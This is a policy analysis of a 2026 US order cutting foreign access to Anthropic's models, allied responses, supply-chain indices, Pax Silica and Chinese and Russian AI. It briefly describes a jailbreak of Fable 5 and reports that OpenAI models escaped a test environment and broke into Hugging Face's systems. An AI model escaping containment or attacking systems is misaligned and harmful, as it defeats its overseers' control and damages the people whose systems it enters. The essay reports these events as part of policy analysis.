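Suppose 500 programmers at a German insurer use an American model that saves each of them 60 minutes a day, and the best substitute saves 50. If the American model is unavailable for 12 working days and the programmers use the substitute, the insurer loses 1,000 hours of work. Without a substitute it would lose 6,000. If each programmer also needs two hours to get used to the substitute, the insurer loses another 1,000 hours, so in a short interruption switching can take as much time as is lost by using the weaker model. In a long interruption the difference between the models matters more, especially if the American model keeps improving.

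Hours are a poor measure of the loss for the insurer's security staff. If only one model can find a certain flaw in the company's software, and attackers obtain a similar model, the loss is whatever they steal before someone repairs the flaw.

Cutting off access to models causes losses sooner than cutting off most other parts of the AI supply chain. A model in an American company's data centre stops working for customers as soon as the company turns it off. By comparison, chips keep working after an export ban, and carmakers ran short of Chinese magnets over several weeks in the spring of 2025. Customers who run open-weight models on their own computers can keep using them after a cutoff.

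A substitute model also offers less protection if the same government could cut off access to it. An insurer that uses Anthropic's model and keeps OpenAI's in reserve is protected against a failure at either company, but not against an American order that covers both.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic first shared its Mythos model in April 2026, only with a limited group of companies and institutions, because it considered the model too good at finding software flaws for general release. According to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), about 200 firms had access by early June, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. On 9 June the company released Fable 5 to the public. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards, and it passes certain questions, including some on hacking and biology, to an older model, Opus 4.8.

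*US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the next day a well-known figure claimed on X to have defeated the safeguards. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. The order covered everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident, including any Anthropic employees in that group.

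Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users those were. Many never log in to Anthropic because they use the models through another company's sales software or programming tool. A firm in Ohio with one Canadian contractor could break the rule without noticing. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

The letter gave no details of the danger. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The technique essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic had watched a demonstration that turned up a few minor, known flaws, and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer can make a model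 completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security defended the order before a House committee in July. He would neither confirm nor deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models' safeguards. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and pointed to CAISI, the government's testing centre, as the body that makes such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but Kessler offered no test results to show that it was serious.

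Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order. An ordinary export licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but such a letter does not need their formal approval. The State Department, which handles relations with allies, therefore had no guaranteed say in a decision that cut off every ally.

### Whether using a model is an export

Washington used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Bureau privately notify one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The order nevertheless applied equally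 to civilians in allied countries such as France and to Russian spies.

Both grounds require an export, and it is doubtful that using a model counts as one. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who sends Fable 5 a question sees only the answer, not the model's parameters or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not alone count as an export. For years, the Bureau also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

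The government's best reply is probably that Fable's answers transfer some of the technology, since another model can be trained on them through distillation. The essay considers this reply weak because the rules exempt the finished, machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The government withdrew the order a week later, which left the main legal question unsettled. Even a good case would give allies little protection, since a lawsuit can easily last longer than the 18 days the order was in force. Congress is also considering a bill that would give the Bureau explicit power over remote access.

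### How access returned

Senior Anthropic staff, including the co-founder Tom Brown, negotiated with Lutnick and other officials for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff could use Mythos 5 again. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained blocked.

On the same day, OpenAI announced that at the administration's request, its new GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of government-approved partners. For the next four days, ordinary customers everywhere had no access to either company's newest models.

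Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Customers began regaining access to Fable 5 the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). MeriTalk reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to strengthen its safeguards against hacking and to cooperate more closely with the government.

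AI Frontiers considers it plausible that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone, not just foreigners, and used export controls because they were available. The timing fits this explanation, since the American public had to wait as long as the French public did. Anthropic was also in a long dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March. If this explanation is right, allies lost access because of a domestic dispute that did not involve them.

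### Reactions among the allies

French politicians were the most outspoken. Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Emmanuel Macron's party, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Jordan Bardella, Attal's far-right rival, and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands also called for AI sovereignty. Macron was more careful. Newsday (2026) reported that he thought it a "good thing" that American officials now saw frontier models as dangerous, but called their response "strictly nationalist". He warned that American AI companies could lose value if access to their products switched on and off, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

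The European Commission avoided criticising Washington. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the leaders that it was in the "mutual interest" of both sides for Europeans to use the best models, and iTnews reports that she praised American efforts to make developers act responsibly. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for close coordination with the Americans but said Europe had to catch up, according to The National. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, disagreed with most of her colleagues, arguing that Europe was better off without models with such weak safeguards.

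Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, wanted countries to diversify. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, wanted the democracies to produce "the second most capable AI" as well as the first, an effort that would benefit his company.

Britain had a closer relationship with the American developers than any other ally. Its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but British users lost the model along with everyone else. Britain had its own dispute with Washington in September.

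### The summit at Évian

The G7 leaders met at Évian from 15 to 17 June, starting three days after the order. On the last day they had lunch with about a dozen heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. It was only the second time business leaders had joined a formal session of a G7 summit, according to *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton 2026). The first was a meeting with internet executives at Deauville in 2011.

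The guest list included at least one AI company from every member country, among them Mistral, Cohere and Japan's Sakana AI. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, sees this as a sign that no other member wanted to rely on the Americans. Altman called for an international forum to set testing standards and assess risks. Gomez left thinking everyone agreed that "we need something".

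The G7 leaders adopted nine statements, on subjects from cancer to critical minerals, but none on AI alone. Their main agreement on frontier models is one paragraph in the *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's risks and opportunities, including in finance, and asked a group of cyber experts to "enhance information sharing and identify best practices". They also encouraged national cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another more.

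The paragraph does not cover who may use the models. Elsewhere in the statement, the leaders call on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions", but that passage is about energy and other commodities. The United States signed the statement while its order against Anthropic was still in force.

Kirton calculates that G7 members have carried out 74% of their earlier commitments on AI and quantum technology, and that the United States has carried out 76%. The Évian commitments should be easier to carry out than most because officials can fulfil them by holding meetings.

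### What became of the trusted partners scheme

The leaders and their officials discussed access in private. According to diplomats cited in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026), several delegations raised the idea of "trusted partners" with Lutnick at the opening dinner. These countries or companies would have been exempt from the ban. Supporters presented the scheme as a way to strengthen allied defences against China. On the same day, the conservative American outlet Human Events reported that the administration would not give G7 allies access to the models.

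Macron said after the summit that the democracies would build a platform for cooperation on frontier models, with common standards, and that ministers would finish the work in September. The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October and discussed AI security. The chair then issued a statement, which carries less weight than a joint declaration. A high-level group on the subject was still only an option, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026).

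The term "trusted partner" remained in use, but for an American programme for companies. An executive order of 2 June had already provided for a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government a model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on partners for early access. The administration reportedly completed the rules in early August but declined to publish them, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). By September American companies were eager to join, though The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* found that outsiders did not understand how the programme worked. In mid-October Conner still could not tell whether the rules prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

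Britain, meanwhile, had learned that its own access was uncertain. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. Politico revealed the request two days after the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, met Trump in New York. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an unnamed official justifying the request "because they're American companies". Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which was then available only to American organisations.

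The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph report in The Straits Times. Developers may again show the institute their models before release, but neither they nor Washington has to.

By early December 2026 the G7 had apparently announced no scheme to give its members a right to American models. Ordinary users in these countries can buy the public versions, as they could before June. Early access remains unsettled, as does access to the versions with fewer safeguards that are most useful for defending software. Before NATO's July summit in Ankara, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the same problem for the wider alliance, with Washington deciding which allies could use the models best suited to cyber operations.

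Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* predicts that such a scheme would rank allies, giving some broad access and others little or none. Events have since gone further, with American companies ranking above even Britain for several weeks in the autumn.

### Small harm or serious warning

A week into the shutdown, AI Frontiers argued that Europe was not much worse off. It expected access to return soon, and it did. Most users could switch to GPT-5.5, which it considered comparable to Fable 5, and Anthropic's other models still worked. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few companies could have come to rely on it.

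By the definition above, most users' loss was immediate but small. Users whose Fable 5 questions were already going to Opus 4.8 would have seen little change in the answers.

Cyber defence is the main exception. No European bank had Mythos when the order came, according to Rose and colleagues. The banks were already worse off than the American firms that had been repairing flaws with the model since April, and the order threatened to prolong their wait for access. The sources disagree about whether the EU itself had the model. Rose and colleagues described it on 16 June as still seeking access, while AI Frontiers wrote three days later that it already had it.

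The harm was also small partly by luck, because the order covered only one company. The best substitutes came from its American competitors, which the government could restrict in the same way, and it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before the Anthropic order ended. If Washington had withdrawn all American frontier models, European users would have had to rely mainly on Chinese open-weight models, which lag furthest in fields such as hacking, where a delay is most dangerous.

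AI Frontiers had a good reason to expect the order to be short-lived. Anthropic needed its foreign researchers to develop new models, so a lasting ban would have damaged the American lead. But Lutnick's letter of 26 June removed much of this obstacle to a lasting ban by exempting Anthropic's foreign employees while foreign customers remained cut off. Companies can also learn to check their users' nationality. In June the law firm Greenberg Traurig was already advising them to work out which of their users were foreign, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A future order could therefore apply only to foreigners, which would make it easier for Washington to keep in place.

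Kessler told Congress that American developers now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate before releasing a model. The tool he had just used on one of them works by cutting off foreigners' access.

The June order showed that the US government can end allies' access to American models in one evening, without consulting them or making an exception for them. The order did little damage, and it is not proof that dependence on these models is already dangerous for most of the economy. The danger is greatest now for the people who defend computer systems, and the government's power to end access will matter more as dependence grows.

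### What allies could withhold in return

The allies' strongest leverage is their supply of the parts and machines for making chips. Withholding these would take effect too slowly to counter an order like the one against Anthropic in June, which took effect the same evening and lasted 18 days. Epoch AI estimates that packaging happens about eight weeks before a finished chip ships. If Japan stopped exporting the insulating film used in packaging, deliveries of new chips would therefore start to fall after roughly two months, or later if manufacturers had film in stock. American developers would also keep the chips they already had.

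Allies could withhold revenue more quickly. American developers earn money from European and Canadian customers, and AI Frontiers adds that companies such as Sweden's Lovable, which build products on American models, give the developers useful data about how people use AI. But a government that told its companies to stop buying American models would cut off the access it was trying to protect.

Allies cannot use their researchers as a threat in the same way, because no democratic government can order its citizens home from San Francisco. Britain could refuse to test American models, but in September the White House was content to let British testers wait. This suggests Washington values British testing less than AI Frontiers assumes in counting it among the allies' strengths.

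The hope of becoming a trusted partner also divides the allies. A government that expects early access for its banks has a reason to stay out of a joint threat, and the threat is weaker with fewer governments behind it. Washington benefits from this division without having to grant the status, as long as each ally thinks it might be next.

The risk of permanently losing customers may be the most effective pressure on Washington. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that limits on American models could help Chinese developers sell theirs abroad. Allied governments do not have to organise this shift, since any company that fears another shutdown can keep a Chinese open-weight model in reserve. But the shift happens gradually, and customers who leave would have to use weaker models. The risk therefore gives American officials a reason to be careful with the next order,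 but it gives allies no way to stop it.

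## Whether allies make the American lead larger

America's allies have little power to stop an order from Washington, but the American position may still depend on them. Goujon and colleagues argue that the United States can match China's scale, meaning both a large market and the factories to supply it, only as part of a coalition. A company with many customers can spread the cost of research and new plants over more sales, and Chinese companies get that advantage from their home market.

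The argument that allies make the American lead larger holds only if allies have capabilities the United States lacks, allied governments act together, and their combined demand is large enough to pay for factories that replace Chinese ones.

### Eight layers, scored from 0 to 4

The index that Goujon and colleagues published in August 2026 divides the technology behind AI into eight layers. One is connectivity infrastructure, which covers mobile network equipment, long-distance links and undersea cables. Another is connected devices, which are phones, computers, robots, electric cars and drones. The top layer, digital applications and services, consists of business software, social media and AI products. Most scores are shares of world supply converted to a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 is the entire supply. Where the data allow, the index assigns supply to the country where the factory is,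 so a phone assembled in Shenzhen for an American company counts for China.

| Layer | United States | Other G7+ | Whole G7+ | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity infrastructure | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
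| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Digital applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Average without AI models | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

Rhodium publishes no overall score, so these averages are not its own. They give seven layers equal weight and leave out AI models, where the scores of the United States, its partners and China add up to 5.4. Shares of one market could add up to no more than 4, but the models score mixes downloads with test results, and two countries can both do well on a test. Including models would raise the averages for the United States, the whole G7+ and China, slightly lower the average for the other G7+ countries, and leave the ranking unchanged.

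By this measure, the United States scores below China, but the United States and its partners together score above it. The index's appendix lists the same layer scores for the G7+ and China. However, its three component scores for connectivity average 2.6 for the G7+ and 1.3 for China, while the published connectivity scores are 2.3 and 1.7. Using the component scores would change the overall averages by less than 0.1.

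The choice of weights matters much more. In semiconductors, cloud and applications, the United States averages 2.2 and China 0.8. In raw materials, energy, connectivity and devices, China averages 2.2 and the G7+ only 1.3. With equal weights, the first three layers, where the G7+ is strongest, carry 43% of the total. The United States would be ahead of China without any allies if those layers carried more than 56%, and China would be ahead of the entire coalition if they carried less than 29%.

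Either extreme can be reasonable, depending on the question. Someone asking who will train the best AI model in 2027 would put most of the weight on chips and cloud computing, while someone asking who will make the world's robots in 2035 would put most of it on materials and devices.

An average can also mislead because strength in one layer often doesn't make up for weakness in another. A data centre without fibre-optic cable is useless however good its chips are. If each side were scored by its weakest layer, China would come first with 0.6 (semiconductors), against 0.3 for the G7+ (raw materials). Goujon and colleagues regard China as the only country with a credible path to making most of the stack by itself.

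### Do allied strengths fill the American gaps?

Allies clearly make the American lead larger in three layers, raising the semiconductor score from 0.7 to 3.2, the connectivity score from 0.5 to 2.3 and the devices score from 0.1 to 1.2. In connectivity, for example, the United States has no large maker of base stations, the equipment that connects phones by radio, and relies mainly on Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung. Allied companies also make a large share of the world's industrial robots, a field in which the G7+ scores 2.5 and China 1.3.

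Allies add little in raw materials, the layer where the United States is weakest. Their 0.2 brings the total to 0.3, less than a tenth of world supply. An ally's surplus electricity cannot run a data centre in Virginia, so American companies would have to build data centres in that country to use it.

The allies also add little to the American lead in models, where they score 0.2. They help indirectly, because Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies make the products that China cannot get. The lead in models would therefore shrink far more if the coalition fell apart than it would grow if the coalition became closer.

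### Will the allies act together?

Goujon and colleagues group these countries because they have reasons to cooperate, but acknowledge that the countries' policies towards China differ. The index still adds up their shares as if one government controlled them. The average of 2.1 is therefore an upper limit on what a coalition could use against China, and the actual figure depends on which countries take part.

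A dispute over radio frequencies shows how easily the group divides. China has set aside the upper part of the 6-gigahertz band for mobile networks, partly so that factories and ports can run machines over them. The United States has given the whole band to Wi-Fi. Canada and South Korea have sided with the Americans, but in 2025 several EU countries signalled that they would follow China, as did Brazil and India. These governments may simply have wanted faster mobile networks, but equipment makers design for the bands that large markets use, and Chinese companies have had a head start on this one.

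Trade with China gives each ally a reason to leave the restrictions to others. China still buys most of its chipmaking machines from foreign companies, so a government that stops its own company from selling there may lose the order to another country's. Disputes with Washington make a joint policy even harder to agree on. In the second half of 2026, the allies had to deal with the aftermath of the June order on Anthropic's models, the White House's attempt to keep new models from British testers, and a plan for tariffs on major trading partners.

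Goujon and colleagues concede that harmonious policymaking in the G7+ is "not today's reality". They look instead for governments to reach the same decisions separately, such as keeping Chinese equipment out of their power grids. That could work for network security, where a country's own measures protect it whatever its neighbours do. It will not produce a common minimum price for magnets or a joint response to a Chinese export ban, and the coalition they describe needs both.

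### Can pooled demand replace Chinese supply?

China is the best evidence that a protected market can create an industry. In the late 2000s, before the switch to 4G, Beijing reportedly told Chinese network operators to reserve at least 70% of their equipment purchases for Huawei and ZTE, and for 5G the quota rose above 90%. Chinese companies had sold no base stations at the start of the century and now match the G7+ in world sales. They also had a very large home market, which now has 1 billion 5G subscribers, compared with about 700 million in the G7+ economies.

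Goujon and colleagues want the allies to do something similar, which they call "China scale without China". They forecast that the Chinese market as a whole will grow twice as much as the American one between 2025 and 2035. But the United States and its partners together would have a larger market for mobile base stations than China in 2035.

Allies could save considerable sums by pooling production. In an invented example, four allies each need 2,500 tonnes of magnets a year, and a magnet factory costs $100 million a year to keep open, plus $40,000 for each tonne it makes. One factory supplying all four could make magnets for $50,000 a tonne, while four national factories would each have to charge $80,000. If Chinese magnets sell for $45,000 a tonne, the shared factory would need $50 million a year in support to match that price, and the four separate factories would need $350 million in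 total.

The three countries without the factory would then depend on the fourth. Goujon and colleagues say allies must accept such dependence on one another, and warn that separate "sovereign" projects would split demand and duplicate plants. After June 2026, though, a European minister could reasonably worry about this dependence if the factory were in the United States.

Time is a bigger obstacle than money to building an allied mineral industry. China accounted for about 90% of the world's growth in cobalt, graphite and rare earth supply after 2020, so the allies' share has been falling. Huawei and ZTE needed more than a decade to catch up, and the allied industry would have to grow while Beijing could still cut off mineral supplies. The allies' best protection in those years is China's dependence on exports, since its factories would suffer if several large markets closed to them at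 once.

### Two versions of 2035

Goujon and colleagues describe two possible futures, "Winning" and "Game Over". They present them as choices, not predictions, and assign no probabilities. Each cell below gives the G7+ score first and the Chinese score second. The averages again weight Rhodium's scores equally.

| Layer | Now | Winning | Game Over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.3 / 3.0 | 1.3 / 2.5 | 0.3 / 3.0 |
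| Energy | 1.3 / 1.6 | 1.8 / 1.6 | 0.8 / 2.6 |
| Semiconductors | 3.2 / 0.6 | 3.2 / 0.6 | 2.2 / 1.8 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 / 0.9 | 3.4 / 0.6 | 2.6 / 1.4 |
| AI models | 2.7 / 2.7 | 3.4 / 1.8 | 2.7 / 3.1 |
| Connectivity infrastructure | 2.3 / 1.7 | 2.6 / 1.4 | 1.7 / 2.3 |
| Connected devices | 1.2 / 2.6 | 1.7 / 1.9 | 0.7 / 2.8 |
| Digital applications and services | 3.1 / 0.8 | 3.5 / 0.5 | 2.6 / 1.3 |
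| Average without AI models | 2.1 / 1.6 | 2.5 / 1.3 | 1.6 / 2.2 |

In "Winning", fear of cyberattacks leads the allies to agree on security standards that keep Chinese suppliers out of critical networks, which gives their own companies a protected market in which to invest. They also put higher tariffs on the Chinese goods they most need to replace, with a further tariff that takes effect automatically if China withholds critical inputs. China retaliates, which leads more companies to find other suppliers. But China still refines most of the raw materials in 2035.

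"Game Over" begins with Washington assuming that partners will give up sovereignty for access to American technology. US tariffs hurt allies as much as China, so the allies build small national industries and quietly accept Chinese money and parts to afford them. Chinese companies win most of the contracts for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, in emerging and middle-income countries, and sell their devices and AI services through those networks. Under pressure over minerals, Washington loosens its export controls. The averages end up almost exactly the reverse of today's.

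The description of "Game Over" contradicts itself on whether China has EUV machines. In the main text, China has built an equivalent to ASML's EUV machine by 2035, but in the appendix the lack of EUV still holds it back. The semiconductor score of 1.8 matches the appendix, which gives China a quarter of the world's advanced logic capacity, so China would presumably score higher if it had its own EUV machines.

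The scenarios also differ in more than the allies' behaviour. "Winning" assumes that Chinese toolmakers fail, that Congress speeds up permits for power lines, and that the gap in compute grows until cheap Chinese models are no longer good enough. "Game Over" assumes the opposite of each. Allied cooperation might cause some of these differences but can't cause all of them, so the gap between the two columns overstates what a coalition could achieve.

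### Pax Silica

The closest thing to such a coalition is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. The founding signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Its architect is Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, he described three lines of work: "membership, policy, and projects".

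Membership has progressed fastest. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in the first weeks, and India followed. Nine more parties signed at a summit in Washington on 25 June 2026, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The same day, the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the Commission had signed for the EU. By late 2026 the signatories were the EU and 26 countries, including five G7 members. Canada is only an observer, like Taiwan, and France takes part only through the EU.

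The group is now broader than Rhodium's G7+. Chile, Argentina and Kazakhstan have minerals, the Gulf states have money and energy, and India has a large market and workforce. The wider membership helps with raw materials, where the G7+ is weakest, but more ore does not solve the shortage of refineries.

Ten of the members signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. They agreed to treat the security of AI technology and its infrastructure as a shared responsibility and proposed five working groups, on subjects from supply chains to AI adoption. The only G7 members among the ten were the United States, Britain and Japan. The Netherlands, the most important country for chipmaking machines, had not signed. Helberg expected it to sign a week later, along with Germany and Sweden, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026).

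The projects have fewer visible results. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains, and hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add to it. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. The $250 million is less than half a percent of the $60 billion the IEA estimates it would take to diversify the supply of magnet rare earths alone.

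A second project, the Silicon Highway, would use AI to check cargo records and speed trusted shipments through customs, starting in Panama. The department offered up to $50 million for it and closed applications on 20 August. By mid-November Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed winner. In the Philippines, tens of thousands of people protested against a planned industrial hub the size of 3,000 football fields, according to Focal News' *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026).

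In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean lists the usual criticisms of Pax Silica: it is not binding, lacks focus, centers on the United States and leaves out Canada and Mexico. He still considers it the best-placed group of its kind. That may be true, since no other group has signed up South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the Gulf states for the same purpose. But a year after its launch, it has mainly collected signatures and has no price guarantees or joint tariffs of the kind "Winning" relies on.

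### Kazakhstan and the rival organisation

China has its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has 29 founding countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia. *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (Chan and Tang, 2026) describes it as China's initiative to shape the global AI agenda. Its members hope for a voice in setting AI standards, whereas Pax Silica offers investment and a place in supply chains, so a country can see good reasons to join both.

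Kazakhstan's AI minister went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica, and three weeks later he was in Shanghai for the signing ceremony of the Chinese organisation. The country has minerals that AI hardware needs and cheap electricity for data centres. It has signed a deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for a "data center valley". Chinese direct investment in Kazakhstan reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. "Everyone is hedging," said Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, who thinks her country is in a very precarious position.

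The State Department objects to this kind of hedging. It told the Associated Press that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica" while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision for AI. It did not define substantive engagement. Signing such an initiative's founding document would seem to qualify, yet Kazakhstan, which signed one, was still a Pax Silica signatory in late 2026.

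Washington has no good way to carry out the threat. Expelling Kazakhstan would push its minerals towards Chinese refineries, which is what Pax Silica exists to prevent. Letting it stay would show other members that they can join both. Singapore, a founding signatory of Pax Silica, has said it is considering the Chinese organisation, and it was still among the ten countries that signed in San Francisco three weeks later. Licensing is a better tool. The United States can require a licence for particular chips and refuse one if it distrusts a particular data centre, whatever groups the host country belongs to.

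Indonesia may be the greater loss because it leads the world in refining nickel. It has joined the Chinese organisation but not Pax Silica. Mari Pangestu, the vice chair of its National Economic Council, said the country should be able to belong to both and "choose the best system".

Kyle Chan of Brookings says the two powers differ in tone because Washington already has a network of allies and can be selective, while Beijing has to court other countries to build one. This gives what he calls "swing countries" some bargaining power for now.

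### Why third countries use Chinese models

Many of these countries already use Chinese AI, whichever group they have joined, and the most obvious reason is price. According to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in January 2026, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. The price advantage has since shrunk, and some American models are now cheaper than Chinese models of similar ability.

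Control is the more lasting attraction, because nobody can take away an open-weight model that a company runs on its own machines. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, benefited from this control in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into its systems. It first asked commercial models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on its own computers to contain the attack.

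Chinese models had over 2 billion downloads on Hugging Face in 2025, 41% of the total, while American models had about 1.6 billion, or 31%. Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than 1.4 billion, and Luong reports that developers had made over 100,000 modified versions of them by March 2026.

However, downloads are a weak measure of how much a model is used. One company's automated systems may download the same model thousands of times, and someone may download a model and never run it. Goujon and colleagues also counted only downloads within a year of a model's release, which leaves out older models that people still rely on, including some of Meta's. The figures show where a model's developer is based, not where its users are, so they don't show how many of the downloads came from Nigeria or Indonesia.

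Ordinary users outside China still mostly choose American AI products. Eight American AI apps were among the world's 20 most used in June 2026, with over 1.4 billion monthly users combined. Eleven Chinese apps had about 1.3 billion, mostly in China and a few emerging markets. Among the top 20 AI websites, Western ones had more than 15 billion visits and Chinese ones 1 billion. Chinese models are stronger among developers, whose customers may not know which model they are using.

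Many buyers use both American and Chinese technology. In September the Saudi company Humain launched a platform built on a Chinese open model, and Saudi Arabia also has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips. Japan is one of Washington's closest partners, but Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, says it will not reject cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications". Companies in the United States also use both. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its spending on AI, partly by sending its engineers' routine work to Chinese models.

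China also pays for some of this adoption. The research group AidData has found Chinese grants and loans for projects that use or support AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, with Nigeria, Zambia and Ghana among the top recipients.

It is doubtful that Beijing gains much power from the wide use of Chinese models. Chinese developers earn little from models they give away, and switching to another model is much easier than replacing hardware. Customers are attracted to models they can download, but China cannot cut off a model once it has been downloaded, which limits Beijing's hold over them. Luong argues that wide use produces data for improving the models, but this works best in China's own factories. A bank in Jakarta that runs Qwen on its own servers does not have to send any data back to Alibaba.

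Beijing would gain more if customers for Chinese models also adopted Chinese chips, data centres and networks. China has few chips to offer, and Goujon and colleagues expect its cloud companies to have limited capacity to compete overseas until 2030. It is stronger in networks, where Huawei and ZTE have made about half of 5G radio equipment sales outside China and the G7 since 2018. By 2030 the countries outside China and the G7+ should have about 3.3 billion 5G subscriptions, more than the two blocs combined, and an installed network is harder for an operator to replace than a model.

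## Russia: weak at the frontier, experienced in war

Russian companies train their own large AI models, but their executives say these are about half a year behind Chinese ones. Sanctions keep the companies from buying the chips they need to catch up. Even so, the Russian army uses AI in many kinds of drone, because guiding a drone takes far less computing power than training a chatbot.

### GigaChat and Yandex's models

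Russia's best-known general models come from Sber, the country's largest bank, and Yandex, its largest internet company. The state controls Sber through a fund that owns half of its voting shares plus one. On 26 November 2026 Sber released GigaChat 4, an open-weight model with 708 billion parameters, 41 billion of which are active for each token (Faisal, *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*, 2026). Experts put the cost of developing Sber's largest model at 4 to 6 billion roubles, or about $50 million to $70 million (Vedomosti, *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября*, 2026). Anthropic agreed to pay xAI more than that every two days for computing capacity alone.

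In a press release carried in ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), Sber says GigaChat 4 can work by itself for several hours and complete over a hundred steps. In its Russian announcement, reported in CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026), Sber acknowledged that foreign models could already do this and presented GigaChat 4 as the first Russian model that could.

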